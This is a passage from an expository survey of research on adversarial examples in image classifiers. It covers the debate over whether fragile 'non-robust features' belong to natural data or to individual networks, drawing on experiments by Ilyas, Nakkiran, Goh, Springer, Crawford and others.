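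Let p be 0.95, d be 400 and η be 0.2. The sign of a single weak clue is right only 58% of the time. Averaging all 400 keeps the mean at 0.2 but shrinks the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√400, or 0.05. The mean is then four standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right 99.997% of the time.

An attacker who can change every value by 0.4 can shift the mean of this average from 0.2 to −0.2, so that its sign is right only 0.003% of the time. The same change cannot reverse the sign of the strong clue, which is always +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, though on ordinary inputs it is less accurate than one that uses the average.

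No classifier can have the best of both on this task. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's error rate is δ, its robust accuracy is at most

δ · p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, because an attacked input can look exactly like a natural input from the other class. In 5% of natural inputs, the strong clue points to the wrong class and the weak clues point to the right one. A classifier with a 1% error rate can get at most a fifth of these inputs wrong, so it must usually follow the weak clues when the two kinds disagree. The attack creates the same disagreement in the other 95% of inputs by reversing their weak clues, so the classifier gets at most a fifth of those right, which is 19% of all inputs.

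More data would not help, because the bound holds even for a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution. But the bound applies only if the strong clue is sometimes wrong. If the clue were always right, as in the invented example at the start, a classifier could be both accurate and robust, though ordinary training might not produce it. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but training with standard losses produces a fragile one.

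Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, on their task, ordinary training gives a common type of linear classifier more than 99% accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. They show that adversarial training makes the classifier rely on the strong clue, so its accuracy and robust accuracy both equal p.

Linear classifiers behaved similarly on MNIST digits. A classifier trained normally gave weight even to pixels that were weakly correlated with the label, while an adversarially trained one ignored all pixels below a certain correlation. Tsipras and colleagues also got a robust classifier from normal training by supplying only the well-correlated pixels. As they added more weakly correlated pixels, accuracy rose and robustness fell.

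This helps explain why robust networks are less accurate on unaltered images. By giving up non-robust features, they lose real information about the label. Ilyas and colleagues add that robust networks should also need more training examples, since they can use less of the information in each one. The leading CIFAR-10 model was trained with 300 million synthetic images, which fits this prediction.

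A feature that is useful on average can still mislead a network on individual images. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.0% of them, and the robust network alone on 4.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the second group to non-robust features that point to the wrong class. Disagreement alone does not prove this, because two ordinary networks trained separately would also disagree on some images. Whether a feature misleads a network also depends on small details of the framing. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from the second group, but other images replaced them and the group's size hardly changed.

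### Rebuilding images from robust features

A theorem about artificial data does not show that photographs contain such features. Ilyas and colleagues could not list a photograph's features and delete the fragile ones, so they used trained networks to select features.

Their first experiment used a ResNet-50 that they had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. The second-to-last layer of such a network turns each image into a list of numbers, from which the last layer computes the class scores. Ilyas and colleagues treated these numbers as the robust network's features and built a new training set as follows:

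1. Take a training image x with label y.
2. Pick another training image at random, regardless of its label.
3. Change the second image in 1,000 small steps until its features in the robust network are close to those of x.
4. Store the result with the label y.

The random starting image has no systematic relation to y, so in principle only the features that the robust network uses should still predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network normally on this robustified set and tested it on real CIFAR-10 images. As a control, they built another set using an ordinary network instead of the robust one. The table gives perturbation budgets as L2 sizes. The larger budget, 0.5, corresponds to a typical change of about 2 steps out of 255 in each color value.

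| Training images | Training method | Unaltered images | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt with the robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt with the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

A network trained in the ordinary way on the robustified images was considerably robust, although its training included no adversarial examples. Ordinary training is therefore not enough to make a network fragile, and the contents of the training images matter too. The result also held for a network with a different architecture, so the robustified images did not simply encode the first network's weights. But these images are not natural data, because adversarial training had already determined which features they would contain.

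Much of the robustness was also lost. At a budget of 0.25, the new network had a robust accuracy of 77.33% on its own training images, 62.49% on robustified versions of the test images and 48.27% on the real test images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with L∞ budgets. Its network kept 42.2% accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at the standard 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Training on robustified data thus protects against very small changes but gives almost no protection at the standard budget.

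### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The second experiment tests the opposite claim, that non-robust features alone can teach a network to classify real images. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class t for each CIFAR-10 training image. They altered the image, within an L2 budget of 0.5, until an ordinary network classified it as t, then labelled the result t. To a person, a typical result is clearly a dog but is labelled "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch on these altered images and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

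They chose the target classes in two ways. With random targets, what a person sees in an image gives essentially no information about its label. With fixed targets, every class maps to the next one on the list, so the visible content does predict the label, but the label is wrong. If all dogs in the training set are labeled "horse", a network that learns what dogs look like will classify dogs in the test set as horses.

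The researchers did the same for restricted ImageNet, in which they grouped ImageNet animals into nine classes such as dog, bird and insect. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 11% on restricted ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
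| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The networks learned to recognise real cats from altered images that no person would call cats. The altered images must therefore have contained information about the target class that also holds for natural images. If the changes had only exploited the first network's random quirks, a second network could not have learned anything about real cats from them.

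The fixed targets give the stricter test. An attack may make an image resemble its target very slightly in robust ways, and with random targets a new network could learn from that resemblance. With fixed targets, the much stronger visible content of each image points to the wrong label. The network trained on these images still gave the correct label to 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and gave only 16.2% the shifted label that was paired with their visible content in training.

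The result reversed when Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make the altered images. With fixed targets, the new network assigned the correct label to 5.8% of test images and the shifted label to 65.5%. It had learned from the visible content, as a person would. So the useful information in the main experiment came from the ordinary network's features, not from the procedure.

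Repeated use of the CIFAR-10 test images does not explain the result either. The networks scored 55% with random targets and 44% with fixed ones on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set. Crawford and colleagues replicated the experiment on the original test set and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%, respectively.

The experiment also helps to decide between explanations based on off-manifold directions. The leftover starting weights that Melamed and colleagues studied matter only in directions in which the data do not vary. A new network could not learn to classify natural images from changes in those directions. At least some adversarial changes must therefore use directions in which natural images vary, even if only slightly, and in which the variation predicts the label. Ilyas and colleagues accept that other adversarial examples may have different causes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023),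 in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether the features are real, since they are of little use to networks that learn without labels.

Medical images contain such features too. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five collections, including X-rays, ultrasound images and tissue slides, in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. They used an L∞ budget of 4/255 and averaged accuracy over the classes, because some classes are much more common than others. The new networks beat chance on all five collections. They reached 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%.

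Mouton and colleagues also found that adversarial training, which discourages a network from using these features, lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 12 percentage points. The largest drop, from 88.55% to 76.08%, was on the tissue slides. All the images were only 32 by 32 pixels, so the loss could differ at clinical resolution.

### Transfer between architectures

If non-robust features are properties of the data, networks trained separately should learn some of the same ones, and a change that reverses a shared feature should cause all of these networks to make errors. Tsipras and colleagues had already noted this in their artificial task, where every classifier produced by standard training relies on the same weakly predictive features.

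Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training five architectures on the fixed-target images, which they had made with a ResNet-50. An architecture that learns well from these images must be good at picking up the features that the ResNet-50 uses. They then trained the same architectures on ordinary images and attacked them with adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50. The attacks more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from the fixed-target images. The same was true when an attack counted as successful only if it produced the intended wrong label. Five architectures is a small sample, but the account predicted this pattern in advance, whereas the formula εmn from the linear account can't be used to predict which networks will share their errors.

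Architecture therefore influences which of the available features a network learns. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) measured how similar 69 architectures are by how well adversarial attacks transfer between them. Changing the architecture affected transfer more than changing the starting weights or training settings did.

### Distance in the data and distance for the attacker

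A non-robust feature is fragile only relative to a perturbation budget, which people choose. Ilyas and colleagues make this precise for two classes whose inputs follow bell curves with opposite means, +μ and −μ, and the same covariance matrix Σ. This matrix records how much the inputs vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of

xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ.

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the inputs vary little. This amounts to measuring distance in standard deviations instead of pixel values, which is called the Mahalanobis distance. A small step in a direction with little variation is long in Mahalanobis distance but uses little of the attacker's L2 budget.

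In a made-up example, a classifier takes two input values. The first has a mean of ±1, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1. The second has a mean of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The second value is more predictive because its mean is two standard deviations from zero, while the first value's mean is only one. The best classifier gives the second value 40 times the weight of the first and is right 98.7% of the time, but a point at the centre of its class is only 0.125 from the decision boundary in L2 distance. If the classifier used the first value alone, that distance would be 1, but accuracy would fall to 84%.

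Ilyas and colleagues prove that the mismatch between the two distances determines how much an attacker can raise the loss. In their theorem, the attacker may choose any change but pays a penalty for its size, with weight C. If the variances of the data along its principal directions are σ₁ to σ_d, the attack raises the loss by

Σᵢ [ (Cσᵢ / (Cσᵢ − 1))² − 1 ].

For a given total variance, this sum is smallest when all the variances are equal, that is, when the two distances agree up to a constant factor. With C = 10 and two variances of 1, the sum is 0.47. If the variances are 1.8 and 0.2, it is 3.12, and almost all of it comes from the direction with variance 0.2. The loss here measures how well the bell curves fit the inputs, so the theorem does not directly give the number of wrong labels.

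A second theorem describes adversarial training in the same setting, for small budgets and with a slightly simplified attacker. The learner still finds the correct means, but replaces each variance σ with a larger one,

σ/2 + 1/λ + √(σ/λ + σ²/4),

where 1/λ grows with the budget. In the made-up example, if 1/λ is 0.1, the first variance rises only from 1 to 1.19, while the second rises from 0.0025 to 0.117. The learner now treats the second value as much noisier than it is, and gives it about the same weight as the first. The distance from the centre of a class to the boundary grows from 0.125 to 0.77, and accuracy falls from 98.7% to 86%.

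This also helps explain why damaging changes look like noise. The fastest way to alter the ordinary classifier's answer is to change almost only the second value, which moves the input at an angle of 83 degrees to the line between the class means. After adversarial training, the angle is 40 degrees. Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version of this for the least favourable class means. This result matches the noise-like changes that Goodfellow and colleagues found for their linear classifier. The theorems do not predict the size of the effect for photographs, which do not follow two bell curves.

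### Fragile parts of meaningful patterns

A non-robust feature might be unrelated to what people see in a picture, such as a faint trace left by the cameras that photographed one class. Or it might be a small part of something meaningful, such as the texture of a dog's nose. In that case, the feature would be fragile because the part is small, and would look meaningless only because an attacker changes it without changing the rest of the dog.

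Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, tested for the second kind by combining the two experiments of Ilyas and colleagues. They trained networks on images with random or fixed target labels, so that only non-robust features could help the networks classify real images. They then ran the networks on robustified test images, in which only robust features should predict the label. If robust and non-robust features were unrelated, the networks should do no better than chance. The table shows the results for images rebuilt with a network adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 0.5. ImageNet-9 has the same nine animal groups as restricted ImageNet, at a lower resolution.

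| Training images | CIFAR-10, original test | CIFAR-10, robustified test | ImageNet-9, original test | ImageNet-9, robustified test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.1% | 69.2% | 94.8% | 54.6% |
| Random targets | 46.8% | 23.4% | 49.2% | 28.6% |
| Fixed targets | 21.9% | 14.3% | 38.3% | 24.4% |

The networks did better than chance, even with fixed targets, where any robust features they learned should have lowered their scores. Springer and colleagues conclude that many non-robust features respond to parts of the same patterns as robust ones, and call the two kinds entangled. The evidence is clearer for ImageNet-9, where the fixed-target network scored more than twice the chance level of 11%, than for CIFAR-10, where it scored 14.3% against a chance level of 10%. The experiment shows that some features overlap, but it doesn't measure what share of them do.

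The conclusion also assumes that robustified images contain only robust features, which Crawford and colleagues doubt. They took a network trained on robustified images and used its features to rebuild the images again. The new images looked like the random images from which the rebuilding started, much as they do when an ordinary network supplies the features. The network had apparently learned non-robust features from images that were supposed to have none. Part of the score on robustified test images could therefore come from fragile features that survived the rebuilding. Crawford and colleagues favour entanglement as the explanation. If a robust feature is a combination of many fragile ones, an image that contains the robust feature must also contain the fragile ones, and ordinary training can learn them separately.

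Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, found more direct evidence inside networks. They added noise to the units in a late layer and measured how much noise in each unit it took to worsen the prediction. They then generated pictures that showed what the sensitive units responded to. For adversarial examples, these pictures recognisably resembled the wrong class that the network had predicted. But most of this work used adversarially trained networks, whose sensitive units may be more meaningful than those of ordinary networks.

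Entanglement could also explain why networks share some fragile features but not others. A dog has many small parts, each enough to identify it, and two networks may rely on different ones. Springer and colleagues rebuilt CIFAR-10 test images with the features of an ordinary network, and a second ordinary network of the same design classified 58.3% of them correctly. It classified 79.9% correctly when they rebuilt the images with the features of a network trained to resist tiny changes, with an L2 budget of 1/16.

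In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) also found a similar pattern in transfer between very different architectures. They made adversarial examples for versions of ResNet-50, with an L∞ budget of 16/255, and counted how often other ImageNet networks gave the intended wrong label. Two of these networks, VGG16 and DenseNet-121, are convolutional like ResNet-50, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image. The vision transformer ViT and the image-and-text network CLIP work quite differently.

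| L2 budget in training ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG16 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 77.9% | 40.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 84.0% | 78.8% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 67.0% | 62.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Adversarial examples made for the ordinary ResNet-50 almost never produced the intended label in ViT or CLIP, so the fragile features of these networks are largely different. Making the source network slightly robust greatly increased transfer to both. Slight robustness seems to make a network respond to a broader set of features, some of which every other network also uses. When the source network was made much more robust, transfer to the convolutional networks fell again, probably because the source network had begun to ignore fragile features that they rely on.

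Robust networks do not necessarily learn the same features. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) compared networks trained with increasing L2 budgets. On ImageNet, different networks' representations became more alike as robustness increased, but this did not hold consistently on CIFAR-10 or on a 100-class version of ImageNet. As robustness rose, the networks' predictions agreed less often on ordinary images, but more often on images rebuilt to contain mainly the features one network uses. Klabunde and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the final layer, and retraining that layer made the predictions more similar. Robust networks therefore seem to use more of the same patterns in an image but still differ in how they turn those patterns into a label.

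## Do these features belong to the data or to the model?

The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is the main evidence that adversarial changes exploit patterns in natural images. The experiment used one network to determine how to alter images, then trained a second network on the altered images with labels that looked wrong. The second network learned to recognise ordinary images, but it may have learned about the first network rather than about images. In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several comments that raised this and other objections, together with replies. Researchers have since tried to separate patterns in the data from the faults of a particular model.

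### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that fool one network and almost no others. An ordinary attack changes an image x until a network f has a low loss for a wrong target class t. Nakkiran's attack instead minimises

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where y is the correct label and f₁ to f₁₀ are ten networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. The first term misleads f, while the second keeps the other ten networks right.

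He tested the examples on a new network that had not been used in the attack, then repeated the fixed-target experiment. The last two columns show how often a network trained on the altered images gave unaltered test images their correct label, and how often it gave them the shifted label that matches what a person sees in the training images.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Correct label after retraining | Shifted label after retraining |
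|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, L∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, L2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The second network learned nothing useful about the target classes from the non-transferring examples. It learned from the visible content instead, as a person would. Yet such examples exist near almost every image, within the standard perturbation limit. They exploit faults, which Nakkiran calls bugs, in one network's weights.

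In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from features. They claim only that ordinary attacks exploit useful patterns, because if so, repairing a network's faults would still leave it fragile. They add that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between features and transfer, since the examples that don't transfer to other networks also don't help a network trained on them classify ordinary images. The claim that useful but fragile patterns exist therefore stands, but they also concede that a network can be fragile at nearly every image for a reason unrelated to those patterns.

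Nakkiran also built a dataset in which, he argues, no fragile pattern predicts the label. Each image is all black (−1) or all white (+1), with random variation of up to 0.1 per pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on these images. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of them, and after a single pass through the data it was robust. Once it had trained long enough to fit 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel reversed its answer on almost every test image. Its output had to change sharply between nearly identical images to fit the wrong labels.

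Engstrom and colleagues point out that the network stays robust on this dataset if either the wrong labels or the overfitting is removed, so the data still matter. But wrong labels are not a predictive pattern, so fragility can depend on the dataset without revealing any regularity that helps a network generalize.

### Other ways for information to leak

The altered images might also contain faint traces of robust features. Suppose a feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by only 0.1. If the target labels are chosen at random, cat images end up at 1.1 when their new label is "cat" and 0.9 when it is "dog", while dog images end up at −0.9 and −1.1. The average is then +0.1 for images labelled "cat" and −0.1 for images labelled "dog". A second network could learn from this difference that positive values go with cats, even though the attack never changed the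 feature's sign in any image.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much a network could learn in this way. He took the ten linear features of a robust CIFAR-10 classifier, whose predictions on at least 80% of test images stay the same under any change of L2 size 0.25. A new linear classifier trained on the random-target images using only these features reached 23.5% accuracy on the real test set, where chance is 10%. Goh compares this with 88%, which appears to be the result for restricted ImageNet. The corresponding CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so the leak could account for a larger part of the result than his comparison suggests. The 23.5% is also a lower limit, because more complex robust features might leak more.

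With fixed targets, the same classifier reached 6.81%, below chance. In the cat and dog example, every cat image is now labeled "dog" and has a robust feature value of 0.9, so a classifier that uses this feature learns to label cats as dogs. Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the fixed-target result, as Ilyas and colleagues had argued. That result ranges from about 22% to 52% across replications on CIFAR-10, but it is always well above chance for ordinary attacks.

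*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) offers a related explanation, that the changes contain patterns people could recognise and that match the new labels. These patterns could help a second network but would not necessarily be robust. The entanglement experiments suggest that a fragile feature can be a small part of something meaningful.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unaltered. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, then kept the 18,768 training images it misclassified and labeled each with the network's wrong answer. A new network trained only on these images scored 49.7% on the real test set. In a more extreme case, he used a digit classifier to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new network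 trained only on these labeled pictures classified 91.04% of real MNIST digits correctly.

The clothing images contain no digits, so the knowledge of digits must have come from the first network through its labels. Wallace describes this as a form of distillation, in which one network learns another's behaviour from its outputs. On this view, the relabelling experiment works by copying the first network, and the adversarial changes are not essential.

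Engstrom and colleagues accept the description but reject the objection, since copying useless quirks would have produced a useless classifier. Nakkiran's examples show this. Their labels also match the first network's answers, but a second network trained on them learned nothing about real cats. Training on an adversarial dataset seems to teach the second network mainly the part of the first network's rule that the attack exploited. If the second network then classifies natural test images accurately, this shows that that part of the rule works on them.

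The accuracy has to be measured on new images, as another of Wallace's experiments shows. He assigned random labels to 32 random points in a square, trained a network to fit them, and trained a second network on adversarial versions of the points with wrong labels. The second network classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly, although the data contained no regularity that could help with new points.

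### A geometric reading of the relabelling experiment

Shamir and colleagues explain the experiment without assuming separate robust and non-robust features. In their dimpled manifold model, the first network's decision boundary is a sheet that passes a small distance ε below the cat images and ε above the guacamole images. An attack moves each cat image down by 2ε and each guacamole image up by 2ε, so each ends up on the other side of the boundary. The second network trains on these displaced images with their new labels.

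According to the model, the second network's boundary first follows the displaced images and then bends by ε to separate them. Near the cat images, the displaced images are at −2ε and labeled "guacamole", so the boundary ends up above them, at about −ε. Near the guacamole images, it ends up at about +ε. The new boundary is therefore close to the old one, and the second network correctly classifies ordinary cats, which are at height 0.

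If this is right, the experiment does not prove that natural images vary in the vertical direction. The second network could learn which way the sheet should bend at each place from the height of the displaced images, then use the visible content of an ordinary image to find its place.

However, this explanation requires the boundary to stay close to the displaced images, and not every classifier's boundary does. If a cat is at position +1 and guacamole at −1, with ε = 0.05, the training points after the attack are (1, −0.1), labeled "guacamole", and (−1, 0.1), labeled "cat". A linear maximum-margin classifier trained on these points relies ten times as much on position as on height, so it labels ordinary cats "guacamole". Shamir and colleagues support their reading of the experiment with a schematic drawing of the boundaries, but the drawing does not show whether real networks form such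 boundaries on photographs.

Nakkiran's results are also hard to explain on this reading. Both his non-transferring attack and the ordinary one move images across the first network's boundary and label them consistently. If a second network simply fitted its boundary closely to the displaced images, it should recover the first network's boundary in both cases, but it did so only with the ordinary attack. A complete geometric account would have to distinguish vertical directions that different networks share from those specific to one network.

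### Adversarial changes as sums of training images

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, derived the contents of an adversarial change for a simple network. It has one hidden layer and separates two classes, labelled +1 and −1. They assume that training continues indefinitely and that the N training images xₙ are nearly perpendicular to one another as lists of numbers. An earlier theorem then gives the network's answer for an input z as the sign of

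F(z) = Σₙ λₙ yₙ (xₙ·z),

where yₙ is the label of image xₙ and every λₙ is positive. The network compares z with all its training images and chooses the class with the greater weighted similarity. The most damaging change of L2 size ε towards a target label t is

ε t · S / ‖S‖, with S = Σₙ λₙ yₙ xₙ.

This change is a faint blend of all the training images, with those from one class added and those from the other subtracted, though it may look like noise.

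A second network trained on the altered images has a decision rule with two parts. One comes from the visible images and their new labels. The other, εF(z)/‖S‖, comes from the adversarial changes and always has the same sign as the first network's output. If the new labels are random, the contributions of the visible images largely cancel. For a test image slightly similar to all the training images, the visible images contribute at most of order d/N, where d is the number of pixel values, while the adversarial changes contribute of order d/√N. With enough training images, the second part is larger and the two networks agree. They can disagree on an input that closely resembles a few training images and has little similarity to the rest.

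The assumptions do not suit photographs, which share broad patterns of light and so are not nearly perpendicular. The theory also requires a perturbation budget that shrinks as the training set grows. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem for any data distribution and any budget, but only for extremely wide networks, in which training hardly changes which hidden units each input activates. The theorem guarantees agreement between the networks only for inputs on which certain scores derived from the training data are large enough and have the same sign.

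We cannot learn what is special about natural data from a theorem that holds for any data distribution. Kumano and colleagues trained a network on random inputs with random labels, added its adversarial changes to fresh random noise, and trained a second network on the result. With 10,000 noise inputs of 10,000 dimensions each, the second network predicted the assigned labels for 99% of the first network's training inputs. The data had no real classes, so the "class features" in the adversarial changes were a record of the first network's training set. The theory explains how adversarial changes can carry what a network has learned, but only the network's accuracy on new natural images shows whether it learned something general.

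The same test was much less successful with real data. Networks trained on altered noise reached 27.9% accuracy on MNIST and 30.2% on Fashion-MNIST, but only 10.2% on CIFAR-10, which is chance level. When Kumano and colleagues added L2 changes to real CIFAR-10 images, the second network reached 77.1% with random targets and 42.8% with fixed ones. They suggest that noise is too unlike photographs for a network trained on it to learn features that work on natural images.

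### Useful with labels, nearly useless without them

If non-robust features are a general part of image structure, networks that learn without labels should also benefit from them. Li and colleagues tested this with three kinds of self-supervised learning, in which the images supply the training task. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar outputs for differently altered versions of the same image. In masked image modelling, it fills in hidden parts of an image, and in diffusion modelling, it removes added noise.

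Li and colleagues used ordinary and robust supervised networks to build two datasets, one meant to contain only non-robust features and the other only robust ones. They trained a network on each dataset with each method, then added a linear classifier to predict the labels from the network's outputs. To compare the methods fairly, they divided each test accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with ordinary images.

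On CIFAR-10, the robust features had a relative accuracy of at least 0.791 with every method. The non-robust features did well with supervised learning, but their relative accuracy fell to 0.433 with contrastive learning and 0.307 with the least successful method. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training rather than real features. They compare these features to backdoor patterns, which are meaningless marks that someone plants in training images to trigger a chosen label.

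Adversarial examples gave a similar result. They transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained for different tasks, even when these had the same architecture. Transfer between supervised networks is therefore limited evidence about images in general, because those networks all learned from the same kind of task.

The features may still be present in the data despite this result. A non-robust feature is by definition a function that predicts the label, and self-supervised training never uses the label. Suppose again that the standard deviation is 0.12 for average brightness and 0.01 for the strength of a fine chequerboard pattern. Perfectly predicting the brightness of hidden pixels reduces the average squared error by 0.0144, while perfectly predicting the chequerboard reduces it by 0.0001, or 144 times less. Training a network to fill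 in missing pixels therefore does little to make it represent the chequerboard, even if the pattern separates cats from dogs perfectly. Contrastive learning may also discard the pattern if the alterations that the network learns to ignore disturb it.

The features can therefore be real correlations between images and labels without being useful for every task. Similarly, a backdoor pattern is a real feature of the dataset someone planted it in. Li and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a truly useful feature should help with many tasks, as the features people use seem to do. Their experiments are good evidence that most non-robust features fail this standard and so are not general-purpose parts of visual structure.

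### Sorting features from faults

Crawford and colleagues developed a way to estimate which kind of weakness a particular adversarial example exploits. They train four copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and average the copies' class probabilities. They then measure how far an attack moves this average, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The score is

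distance between the copies' outputs for the original and altered image / average distance between their outputs for natural images of the two classes.

A score near 1 means the change affects the copies about as much as replacing the image with a real one from the target class. A score near 0 means the copies hardly respond, so the attack has exploited a fault specific to one network. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that score below 0.10. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network so that its loss stays low when its weights change slightly.

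| Training | L∞ budget | Robust accuracy | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Sharpness-aware | 1/255 | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| Sharpness-aware | 3/255 | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary, on robustified images | 3/255 | 42.2% | 40.3% |
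| Ordinary, on robustified images | 8/255 | 2.0% | 9.6% |

For an ordinary network, most successful attacks at the smallest budget exploit faults specific to that network, but almost none do at the standard budget. Nakkiran searched for non-transferring examples at 8/255 and found them for almost every image, so such faults still exist at the standard budget. An ordinary gradient attack at that budget, however, usually finds a change that also works on the copies, probably because predictive patterns have shaped the network's response most strongly.

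Crawford and colleagues checked the distinction by applying random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to adversarial images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The attacked network had learned to recognise natural images despite such changes. It still gave the wrong target label to 95.1% of the ordinary adversarial images, but to only 3.9% of those made with Nakkiran's method. It gave 85.7% of the Nakkiran images their original label again. New networks trained on these non-transferring images also learned almost nothing, with accuracies of 11.3% for random targets and 7.8% for fixed ones.

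Sharpness-aware training provides further evidence that the weaknesses are distinct. It reduced the share of attacks that exploit individual faults but did not make the shared features more robust. With both sharpness-aware and ordinary training, the smallest change that manipulated those features averaged 0.013 per pixel value, compared with 0.051 for adversarial training.

The score also bears on a dispute about robustified images. Li and colleagues trained networks on such images with four learning methods, and the worst result was a robust accuracy of 0.23% at 4/255. They infer that the data cannot be the only source of fragility. But Crawford and colleagues also trained a network on robustified images, and fewer than a tenth of the successful attacks on it at 8/255 scored below 0.10. Most of the attacks exploited features that the copies shared, which is further evidence that the images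 still contained non-robust features. The low robust accuracy therefore reflects the procedure's failure to remove these features, and does not show that a network with only robust features would still be fragile.

A high score is weaker evidence about the data than a low score is about the model, because the copies share a design and may share a bias that comes from it. Crawford and colleagues write that the dataset does not uniquely determine the features, which also depend on how a network processes its input. They expect most examples to lie between the two extremes.

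### What would show that a pattern is in the data?

Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of a non-robust feature. Nakkiran considers it vacuous because every dataset has such features. For example, a function could equal the average brightness of an image on every natural image but have the opposite sign on all other inputs. It would predict the label as well as average brightness does, but it would be fragile because almost any tiny change to a natural image produces an input that is not a natural image. This fragility comes from an arbitrary choice about unnatural inputs, not from the photographs.

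Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, found a similar problem among linear features, which leave no such choice. For a linear feature with weights a and standard deviation s, robust usefulness is

γ = ρ − ε‖a‖*/s,

the feature's correlation with the label minus the number of standard deviations by which an attacker can shift it. Here ‖a‖* is the length of a for an L2 budget, or the sum of its absolute values for an L∞ budget. Suppose one feature has a correlation of 0.8 and an attacker can shift it by 0.1 standard deviations. A second, unrelated feature predicts nothing, and the attacker can shift it by 3. Their normalised sum has a correlation of 0.57, and with an L2 budget the attacker can shift it by about 2.1, so it counts as useful and non-robust. Yet all its predictive power comes from the robust part.

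Engstrom and colleagues agree that their definition allows such mixtures, but argue that mixtures cannot explain their results. An attack on a mixture would reverse only the useless part. In the fixed-target images, the predictive part would still match the original class, so a new network trained on them would learn the wrong labels. The case for fragile features in the data therefore depends more on the experiment than on the definition.

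Natural images could also provide direct evidence. If typical cats and dogs differ in some measurement by less than an attacker can change it, the attacker can give a cat a value that is natural for dogs. The measurement's fragility then does not depend on how a function treats unnatural inputs. Goh looked for linear features of this kind in CIFAR-10 pictures of frogs and trucks. None of the main directions of variation was clearly both useful and fragile, and the finer patterns tended to be less useful as well as less robust. But he could combine many weak, fragile directions into one useful, fragile feature, as the theory of Tsipras and colleagues predicts.

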